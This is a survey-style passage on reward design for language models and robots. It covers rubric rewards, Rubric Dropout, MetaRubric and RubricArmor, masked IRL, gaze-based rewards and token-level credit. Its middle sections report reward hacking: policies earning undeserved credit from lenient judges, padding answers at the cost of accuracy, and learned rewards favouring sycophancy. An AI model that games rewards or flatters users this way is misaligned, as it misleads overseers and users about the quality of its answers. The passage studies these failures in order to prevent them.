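With a rubric, engineers decide in advance what to reward, whereas those who edit a trained reward model must first find out what it rewards. They write criteria, such as "states the correct dose", and a language model checks an answer against each one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes rubrics written for a single prompt from constitutions, whose principles apply to every prompt. Crome also relied on attributes listed by a language model, but used them to make training pairs. In rubric scoring, the criteria produce the reward directly, so a feature that no criterion mentions should not be able to raise it.

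### Computing the reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalized weighted sum. Let wₖ be the weight of criterion k, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Let gₖ be 1 if the judge finds that the description fits the answer, and 0 if not. The reward is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|,

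which always lies between 0 and 1. An answer earns a criterion's weight by having a desired property or by avoiding a fault.

A rubric for "What is 17 × 6?" might give a weight of 5 to the correct result, 2 to working that a reader can check, and −3 to irrelevant material.

| Answer | Points out of 10 | Reward | Reward without the third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "102, since 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42" | 5 + 2 + 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
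| "102" | 5 + 0 + 3 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Correct result and working, then a history of multiplication | 5 + 2 + 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| A history of multiplication, then "112" | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full rubric rewards the useful working and penalizes the history, whereas a per-word penalty would lower the score for both. But if nobody had thought to include the third criterion, the history would not lower the score, and the padded answer would tie for first place.

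### A constitution turned into 329 criteria

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a much larger rubric from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the document into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale and notes for the judge. Each criterion had to cover one behaviour and run in one direction, so feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft became separate criteria. Another criterion measures how far a model wavers when a user argues cleverly for crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits. If the user makes no such argument, the answer scores 0, which means no violation.

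Many of the criteria hardly ever distinguish between answers to a given kind of prompt. The researchers therefore used only the 89 whose scores varied enough in at least one of their four test settings or whose weights they planned to change.

To set the weights, they used three language models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored candidate answers on the 89 criteria. It also ranked the same answers by how well they followed the constitution, with the full text in its prompt. The researchers then fitted a reward

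r(x, y) = Σ βₖφₖ(x, y)

to the rankings, where φₖ is the score on criterion k and βₖ its weight. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the chance of picking an answer from those left is proportional to exp(r).

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The positive weight means that when two answers scored equally on the other 88 criteria, Gemma tended to rank the more sycophantic one higher. The reason may have been something that accompanied sycophancy but that the rubric doesn't measure. Still, engineers can see and change this weight before training, whereas OpenAI recognized the flattery in its GPT-4o update only after release.

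### Scoring sycophancy with a second prompt

An answer alone rarely shows whether a model is flattering the user or discriminating against someone. A poem may deserve its praise, and a low rating of a female job applicant may reflect her qualifications. Gaebler and colleagues gave the judge a tool that removes the user's opinion from the prompt and gets a fresh answer from the same model. The judge compares the substance of the two answers, ignoring tone and length, and rates the shift from 0 to 4. For example, if a user says they dislike a proof and the model gives it a 3, but the fresh answer gives it a 5, the model has moved towards the user's view. To test for discrimination, the tool removes names, pronouns and other signs of identity that have no bearing on the task. Two answers can differ by chance, so the method relies on averages over many comparisons.

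This separates agreement that depends on the user's opinion from agreement the model would have given anyway, which the edits by Fein and colleagues could not do. It doesn't measure correctness, so a model that praises every bad poem regardless of the user's opinion has a sycophancy score of zero.

A penalty on this score alone might teach a model to contradict people, so the researchers also penalized shifts away from the user's view. For each prompt, they took the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set, then fine-tuned the model on these answers. They then had the trained model rate the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. In all three models, stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings. The effect carried over from poems and mathematical solutions to arguments, which were not in the training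 data. Some of the gap remained, partly because the judge's scores are imprecise. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, did not consistently decline.

### Biased labels that the criteria cannot express

A rubric can also limit what a reward learns from faulty labels. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs to a person. Women made up at least 90 per cent of the workers in one job and at most 10 per cent in the other. The researchers reversed preference labels that went against the stereotype, each with a probability between 0 and 1. They then trained a rubric reward and five ordinary reward models on the altered labels, and fine-tuned policies on the answers that each reward selected.

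With the ordinary reward models, more bias in the labels led to substantially more stereotypical recommendations, and the effect spread to film recommendations, but with the rubric, the share of stereotypical recommendations hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the discrimination criterion, which measures whether gender affected the answer but not which gender benefited. No weight on that criterion can favour recommendations that fit the stereotype over those that reverse it, although other criteria could still correlate with the stereotype.

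The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The researchers fitted it to 200 hiring pairs together with unaltered rankings from the other three settings, but trained the ordinary reward models on 400 hiring pairs alone, so dilution of the hiring data may account for part of the difference. The restriction that protects a rubric also prevents it from learning a legitimate preference that its criteria cannot express.

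All these experiments used the rewards only to select from existing answers. The policies never searched for new answers that would score highly, and Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves reward hacking untested.

### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One judge supplied the reward during training. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the two rewards came from the judging.

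Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. The table shows the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel on the untrained model's answers | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% medicine, 75.8% science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
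| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini's 83 per cent agreement on medical answers was little indication that the panel would eventually reject most of the new credit. A judge's reliability often differs between the answers used to audit it and those produced by a policy trained against it. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the judge in much the same way.

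The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three types. In 36 per cent, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35 per cent, the judge inferred something the answer had not stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted a related claim or a mere mention of the topic. The proportions were similar for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors.

Engineers who cannot run a panel can monitor the policy itself. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and compared the probability the policy gave those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. During training, it tracked the panel's reward with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 and stopped improving at about the same time as that reward, while the training judge's reward kept rising.

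### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a stronger judge cannot score answers on a criterion that is missing from the rubric. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge against the base model it started from. Three judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they worked without it.

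| Quality | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The second set of judges had instructions that named the first five qualities in the table and called for special attention to false claims, which probably made them harsher on long answers. But the loss of factual correctness is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste, especially in medicine.

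On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the trained policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.32, so scoring with another rubric would not have revealed the problem. But judges without a rubric rated its HealthBench answers slightly lower overall than the base model's, at 4.41 against 4.64.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap to how the rubrics weight their criteria. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria that check for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while those that check for the absence of errors or unwanted material carried 8.6 per cent.

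Criteria of the first kind encourage padding because the policy writes without access to the rubric, so covering more facts gives it a better chance of including those that earn credit. Suppose nine criteria each require a particular fact, a tenth requires that the answer contain no false statements, and all ten have equal weight. If an extra sentence has a 10 per cent chance of supplying a missing fact and a 5 per cent chance of introducing the first false statement, it adds 0.010 to the reward and subtracts 0.005 on average, so including it raises the expected reward. Once the answer contains one false statement, the tenth criterion is lost and further false statements don't lower the reward.

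The policy changed as this reasoning predicts. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria its answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational. They did not test the explanation directly by rebalancing the rubrics and training again.

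### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every training step. For instance, an answer that opens with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves a random share f of the criteria out of the reward and draws a new selection at each step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with one another.

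On average, dropout only scales down each answer's lead over the others, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that. But dropout also makes some leads less reliable than others. Suppose two answers each lead a third by 4 points, one through a single criterion of weight 4 and the other through four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but the first answer loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. A model should therefore be slower to learn a trick that satisfies a single criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. By the same reasoning, dropout should be least effective against padding that meets many criteria at once.

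GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded answers to questions outside the training data. For an 8-billion-parameter model with f at about 50 per cent, the average score late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Dropout slowed the late decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without.

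The gain on medical questions is less certain than the gain on ResearchQA. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, but they trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on medical questions with the same dropout rate. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent without dropout, so the gain disappeared when they repeated the experiment.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria overlap, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes the requirement half the time. It scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain depends on comparing it with the weaker of the two repeated runs.

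### MetaRubric

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, focus on judges giving credit for things an answer doesn't contain. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. A criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

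One test measured how often judges give credit when the required content is missing. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the judges kept 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of the credit, respectively. The required content therefore made a surprisingly small difference to whether the judges gave credit.

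MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 give a credit of 0.1. The method also multiplies the rubric reward by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the answer's scores for relevance, coherence and concision. Padding can therefore reduce the rubric reward by up to half, even if no criterion mentions it. Another part of the reward depends on whether a small separate model can answer questions about the case using only the policy's answer.

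The rubric also changes during training. More weight goes to groups of criteria that the policy fails unusually often, and a language model rewords ambiguous criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A new wording takes effect only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the meaning is unchanged.

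On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, three small models trained with MetaRubric scored 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points higher than with GRPO and a fixed judge. This is useful evidence because the test is scored by counting correct answers, without a rubric. But other reinforcement learning algorithms came within 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points of these results without MetaRubric. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore didn't require a better rubric, and the remaining differences could be chance because each setting was run only once.

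### RubricArmor

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding gaps in a rubric before training starts. A language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For a question about the capital of France, the first rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia, and the revised rubric also checked the location. Luo and colleagues' check for robots needed failures that the starting policy already produced, whereas RubricArmor uses a language model to generate them.

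Across nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best alternative and 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell without the deliberately bad answers, to 71.7 per cent when the attacking model only described possible defects and to 72.8 per cent when it wrote passing answers without trying to make them bad. The average number of criteria barely changed, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

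Policies trained on these rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, including every measure that adjusts for length or style. Yang and colleagues did not track the training reward against an independent judge, so their evidence on reward hacking is indirect. The method can repair only defects that the attacking model finds and the confirming model verifies.

### Relevance and omission

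The hiring experiment suggests that a rubric keeps some irrelevant features out of the reward. But the medical policy's answers nearly tripled in length, although hardly any criterion rewarded length directly. Longer answers met more of the criteria, and very little counted against them. Rubrics mostly go wrong by ignoring qualities that nobody listed, unlike ordinary reward models, whose main problem is rewarding features that nobody chose.

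A rubric can also list irrelevant features. One of the medical rubrics used in the dropout experiments concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. It requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and two synonyms for the condition, each used at least twice. None of these would help a parent much, but even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would reward a policy for producing them.

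Rubric Dropout cannot supply a missing criterion, since its average reward still comes from the same list. MetaRubric's general penalty for padding and RubricArmor's search for bad answers address omissions, but only those that MetaRubric's designers or a language model foresaw. Rubrics therefore filter for relevance only within the criteria they list. A written list is still an improvement for engineers who want to correct a reward, because people can read it and argue about it. However, someone has to judge the trained policy's answers without the list to find out what it lacks.

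## Telling the reward learner where to look

A rubric replaces the learned reward with a written list, while other methods keep the learned reward and add information about which parts of the input matter. That information can come from a person's instructions, where people look, or the reward model's own attention. Instructions have the strongest evidence so far, because they specify something that the training examples leave ambiguous. The reward model's attention can speed up training, but it adds no information about quality beyond what the model already contains.

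### Instructions that rule out variables

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour likely. When there are only a few demonstrations, many different rewards fit them. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. At each step the reward function takes 19 numbers as input: the position and orientation of the gripper, the positions of the laptop and the person, and the height of the table. If someone guides the mug in a curve around the laptop, the path alone doesn't show whether the robot should avoid the laptop, stay near the person or move in curves.

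The learned reward r(s | ℓ) depends on the situation s and an instruction ℓ. A path's score is the sum of the rewards along it. The method assumes that people choose a path with probability proportional to exp(score), which extends the Bradley-Terry assumption from two options to all possible paths. Ordinary training picks the reward that makes the demonstrated paths most probable.

Masked IRL also has a language model, GPT-4o, read the instruction and mark each of the 19 inputs as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). Training then minimizes

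L_IRL + λ · average of Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|,

where L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the situation s with a random number between 0 and 1 added to input j, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term, the masking loss, penalizes the reward for changing when an irrelevant input changes. Relevant inputs drop out of it because 1 − mⱼ is zero for them.

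In a simplified version of the coffee task, the laptop is at position 0 on a line, the person is at position 1, and the mug is at some position p between them. The instruction is "Stay away from the laptop". One candidate reward is the distance to the laptop, p. Another is minus the distance to the person, −(1 − p) = p − 1. The two always differ by exactly 1, so they rank paths of equal duration identically and explain the demonstrations equally well. The instruction doesn't mention the person, so the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant. When training shifts that position from 1 to 1.3, the first reward stays the same and the second falls by 0.3 at every step. The masking loss therefore favours the first. If the person later sits down right behind the laptop, maximising the second reward would mean bringing the coffee to the laptop.

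People often give instructions that leave out the object they refer to. If someone says only "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the detour avoided. It might return "Stay away from the table", and the method builds the mask from that. If several readings fit, it returns all of them.

### Gains from masking, and wrong masks

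To test the method in simulation, Hwang and colleagues defined preferences over five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A simulated user could want more of each feature, want less of it or not care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. The main measure was how often the learned reward gave the higher score to the better of two unseen paths.

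The LC-RL baseline gave the reward network the instruction but no mask, and the explicit masking baseline set the irrelevant inputs to zero. Masked IRL beat earlier language-conditioned methods by up to 15 per cent. LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it, and explicit masking needed up to 33 per cent more, so most of the reduction in data came from having a mask at all.

The masking loss does better than explicit masking when the mask is wrong. Explicit masking worked well with correct masks but poorly with those from the language model, because a reward cannot use an input that the mask has wrongly removed. The masking loss only penalizes the use of such an input, so the reward can still learn to use it if the demonstrations depend on it strongly enough.

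Wrong masks were common, as the researchers found by comparing the language model's masks with the correct ones.

| Instruction | Share of marked inputs that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that the model marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the marked inputs were irrelevant, and the masking loss does not correct this. Clarification recovered the intended instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. It removed many irrelevant inputs but also a few relevant ones, perhaps because it sometimes named the wrong object.

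Masked IRL trained on clarified instructions had a win rate on new preferences 21.4 per cent higher than that of LC-RL trained on the ambiguous ones. This estimate is favourable because it combines the effects of clarification and masking, covers only six preferences that each concern one object, and comes from training on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

For the physical arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by moving the arm by hand. The researchers measured regret, the true reward of the best available path minus that of the path chosen using the learned reward. With masks from the language model, regret was 44.8 per cent lower than with LC-RL, and with correct masks it was 59.4 per cent lower. One test instruction was to keep the mug close to the table and away from the person's face. According to the project page for *Masked IRL*, LC-RL often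 failed to do both at once, while Masked IRL succeeded and also kept the mug upright.

These are better tests than accuracy on held-out comparisons, because they measure the behaviour the reward selects. But the robot chose from a fixed set of paths, so it could not find a strange new path that the reward overrates, as the spinning Reacher arm did. A mask also cannot correct a relevant input that the reward uses in the wrong form, such as the spoon's position in the feeding task.

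### Adding the features a reward lacks

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, a method that instead starts with too few features and adds them one at a time. ALGAE fits a reward that is a weighted sum of the current features, then finds the path with the highest reward. A language model compares that path with the human demonstration, names one feature that would explain the difference, and writes code to compute it. ALGAE then refits the weights. For a robot that waters plants, the missing feature might be the height of its hand above the pot.

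ALGAE can therefore repair some errors that a mask leaves in place. If a reward sent the spoon behind the head, the comparison would show the robot's path next to one that stopped at the mouth, and the language model could propose distance to the mouth as a missing feature. The method checks the reward by looking at the behaviour it produces, which a fixed set of comparisons doesn't do. It also automates the addition of a missing feature, which is what fixed the scratching robot.

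Peng and colleagues measured performance on a scale from 0, for the worst path, to 1, for the best. In one task a simulated arm had to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, and they moved the laptop after training. ALGAE scored 0.93. A language model that proposed all the features at once, without seeing the robot's mistakes, scored 0.54, or 0.61 if it also chose the weights. A reward learned from the raw inputs scored 0.38, the same as choosing paths at random. The language model on its own tended to propose many irrelevant features, which hurt performance more on a real four-legged robot working among household clutter.

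When the arm had to keep its distance from a person, ALGAE did no better than the language model that chose features and weights in one attempt. Both scored 0.53 after the change of layout. In the experiments, ALGAE decided whether to add another feature by comparing the robot's path with the demonstration using the true list of features, which a household robot would not have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead, but they did not test it.

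### Eye movements as evidence of intent

People also reveal what matters to them by where they look. For *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019), Saran, Thomaz and colleagues had 20 people wear eye-tracking glasses while teaching a robot. In one task, each person was told to place a ladle either to the right of a bowl or to the left of a plate. The bowl and plate were next to each other, so the ladle ended up in the same gap either way, and its position did not reveal which instruction the person was following. But on average, people looked longer at the object named in their instruction.

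The researchers put this into Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates how probable each possible reward R is given the demonstrations D. With gaze data G, the rule becomes

P(R | D, G) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R | G).

The first factor measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The second should be high for rewards that agree with the gaze data. The formula for it is

−Σ fᵢ/fⱼ,

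where fᵢ is the time spent looking at object i, and the sum covers every pair in which object i got more looking time than object j but has less weight in the reward. If someone looks at the bowl for three seconds and the plate for one, a reward that gives more weight to the plate scores −3, and one that gives more weight to the bowl scores 0. (A probability cannot be negative, so the formula must work as a penalty.)

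When people had demonstrated with their own hands, gaze reduced the loss in true reward by an average of 67.4 per cent across 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. That average combines a fall from 0.678 to 0.046 for the bowl instruction with a fall from 0.036 to 0.021 for the plate instruction, where the loss was already small. When people had moved the robot's arm instead, the average reduction was 53.7 per cent.

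Gaze was probably less useful in the second case because people also watched what was difficult. In a pouring task, people guiding the arm switched their gaze between objects 12 times as often as those using their own hands, and often glanced at the gripper. Looking time therefore reflects both importance and effort. The study is a proof of concept with two candidate objects, but it shows that gaze supplied information the demonstrations lacked. Later work such as *GABRIL* (2025) has used gaze in imitation learning, where a policy copies demonstrations without a learned reward.

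### Predicted reading times

Preference datasets for language models rarely include eye-tracking data, so Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) predicted it in *Seeing Eye to AI*. They used two existing networks, trained on recordings of readers' eye movements, to estimate how long a reader would look at each word of a prompt and answer. Their method, GazeReward, feeds these estimates to a reward model alongside the text, either as a separate sequence or added to the representation of each word.

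The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a language model, on about 6,000 preference pairs from each of two collections. On OASST1, a set of conversations written and rated by volunteers, accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent with text alone to between 68.3 and 71.5 per cent, depending on which gaze features they used and how they added them. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 53.3 per cent to between 57.9 and 62.4 per cent. These are averages of three runs on test sets of about 400 pairs. The largest reported gain, a relative increase of 46.9 per cent, was on RewardBench, where adding gaze raised a Mistral reward model's accuracy from 41.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing, to 60.5 per cent. This is still far below the 81.2 per cent of the ordinary reward model in the Crome experiments.

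Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, start from a fact about reading. A reader takes in some of the text around the word they are looking at, and in English this region extends further to the right than to the left. GazeReward assigns all of the reading time to the word itself. Lee and colleagues spread the time Tⱼ predicted for token j over each nearby token i, with weight

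k(j→i) = exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²),

where σ takes one value to the left of the word and another to the right. They rescale the weights from each token so that they add up to one, and the new reading time of token i is the sum of what it receives from all tokens:

gᵢ = Σⱼ Tⱼ · k(j→i) / Σᵢ′ k(j→i′).

The reward model learns both values of σ during training. In one setting, they averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those averages, the first token to the left gets a weight of 0.46 before rescaling, the first to the right gets 0.96, and the fourth to the right gets 0.51.

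The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over six random seeds.

| Preference data | Language model | How gaze enters | GazeReward | With spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Separate sequence | 68.38% | 74.73% |
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Added to each word | 70.30% | 71.89% |
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B | Separate sequence | 69.23% | 74.81% |
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B | Added to each word | 69.27% | 71.17% |
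| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | Separate sequence | 59.48% | 62.64% |
| UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B | Separate sequence | 65.65% | 74.20% |

Accuracy rose in every setting, by 1.6 to 8.6 points. The resemblance to human reading explains little of the gain. On OASST1, accuracy was 74.19 per cent with the same σ on both sides and 74.81 with two different values, and on HelpSteer2 the learned region extended further to the left. Some of the gain may come from greater stability. Without spreading, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 4.92 points in the third row of the table, and spreading reduced it to 1.32. Lee and colleagues suggest that smoothing makes the model less sensitive to errors in individual predicted times.

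A network, rather than a human reader, produces the reading times for these answers. It computes them from the same text that the reward model already receives, so they cannot contain anything about a particular answer that the text doesn't. In the ladle experiment, by contrast, gaze distinguished between two identical placements. Predicted times may still help when there is little training data, by making some property of the text easier to detect, but that property could be spurious. For example, longer answers take longer to read, so a sequence of reading times might give the reward model a convenient measure of length. A useful control would replace the predicted times with something simpler, such as the number of letters in each word. Lee and colleagues' tables don't include even a reward model without gaze.

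Higher accuracy on held-out pairs also doesn't show that a reward model filters for relevance. Those pairs come from the same source as the training data, so spurious features predict their labels too, as the results for balanced data and Crome suggested. To show that gaze directs a reward model towards relevant features, researchers would need to test it on pairs in which length or style favours the worse answer. They would also need to use the model to train a policy, which Lopez-Cardona and colleagues leave to future work.

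### Spreading the reward by attention

A reward model also has a form of attention of its own. When it scores an answer, its last layer builds the final representation as a weighted average over the tokens, and the weights indicate how much each token contributed. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use these weights to make training easier. A policy normally gets a single score at the end of an answer and must work out which of several hundred tokens earned it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), gives token t the reward

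r̂ₜ = β · αₜ · r + (1 − β) · r · [t is the last token],

where r is the score of the whole answer, αₜ is the attention weight on token t, rescaled so that the weights add up to one, and the bracket is 1 for the last token and 0 otherwise. With β = 0 this is ordinary RLHF, and with β = 1 attention determines the whole distribution.

*RED*, from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), obtains credit from changes in the score. A reward model's final layer reads the representation at the last token, but it can just as easily read the one at any earlier token and so score an unfinished answer. The credit for a token is the score after it minus the score before it:

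r̃ₜ = r(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

This uses the regression that the reward model has already learned, so it needs no further training.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to the answer "Great question, it's 102". The attention weights and the scores of the unfinished answers below are invented.

| | Great | question, | it's | 102 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
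| Credit under ABC, β = 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Score so far (0.5 for the prompt alone) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.0 | |
| Credit under RED | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

RED can assign negative credit to a token, while ABC gives every token credit of the same sign as the final score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ABC therefore treats the good and bad parts of an answer alike.

The table below shows the average reward during training in Chan and colleagues' experiments, including a version that spread the score evenly over the answer.

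| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answering in a dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC matched ordinary RLHF's best reward in fewer than half as many steps. In the dialogue task, a language-model judge preferred its answers to those of ordinary RLHF 69 per cent of the time. But spreading the reward evenly produced most of the reward gain on that task, so the benefit came mainly from frequent feedback and only slightly from using attention to distribute the reward.

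Li and colleagues got worse results with ABC. On Nectar, a collection of ranked answers, it ended with a lower reward than ordinary PPO for both language models they tested. They suggest that attention weights don't reflect each token's true contribution. This is plausible because by the last layer the representation of "102" also contains information about the words before it, and a token with a high weight may contribute something that the reward head doesn't use.

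RED raised the reward model's score on all three language models, but GPT-4's judgements were less clear. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 rated the trained policy better than the starting model, and how often worse.

| Language model | Method | Reward model's score | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
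| LLaMA3-8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO with RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

For LLaMA-7B, the improvement is large by either measure. For the two newer models, RED won more comparisons but also lost more, so the margin hardly changed even though the reward model's score rose. Faster optimization of an imperfect reward could produce this pattern. Chan and colleagues warn of the same risk for their method, though they saw no extra overoptimization in their experiments.

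### Why internal credit inherits the reward model's errors

In the four-word example, both methods give 60 per cent of the credit to the compliment. This accurately reflects the reward model's response to compliments. Training then reinforces "Great question" directly and immediately, whereas ordinary RLHF would have spread the effect over the whole answer.

Neither method can remove the error in the long run. ABC only changes when the reward arrives, and the total for each complete answer stays at r. RED lowers the total by the score of the prompt alone, which is the same for every answer to that prompt and so cancels out, as b(x) does in a preference pair. The best policy therefore does not change. Both papers prove this and present it as reassurance that redistribution cannot make the objective worse. The proof also rules out any improvement to the objective, so a policy that flatters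 because the reward model scores flattery highly will still be optimal.

Newer methods measure each token's influence more carefully. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define it as the drop in score when a meaningless padding token replaces the original. Testing each token separately would be slow, so they estimate all the drops together from the gradient:

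Iₜ ≈ ∇R(eₜ) · (eₜ − e₀),

where eₜ is the vector that represents the token, e₀ the one for padding, and ∇R(eₜ) the gradient of the score with respect to eₜ. The saliency maps of robot rewards used the same kind of derivative to diagnose errors, whereas here it becomes part of the training signal.

The reward model scores each step of a solution, and each token gets its step's score plus a bonus proportional to its influence. Across seven sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.8 per cent accuracy when trained this way, compared with 48.0 per cent when rewarded only for correct final answers. Accuracy is better evidence of improvement than a higher reward because it doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. But the method adds both step scores and token bonuses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonuses.

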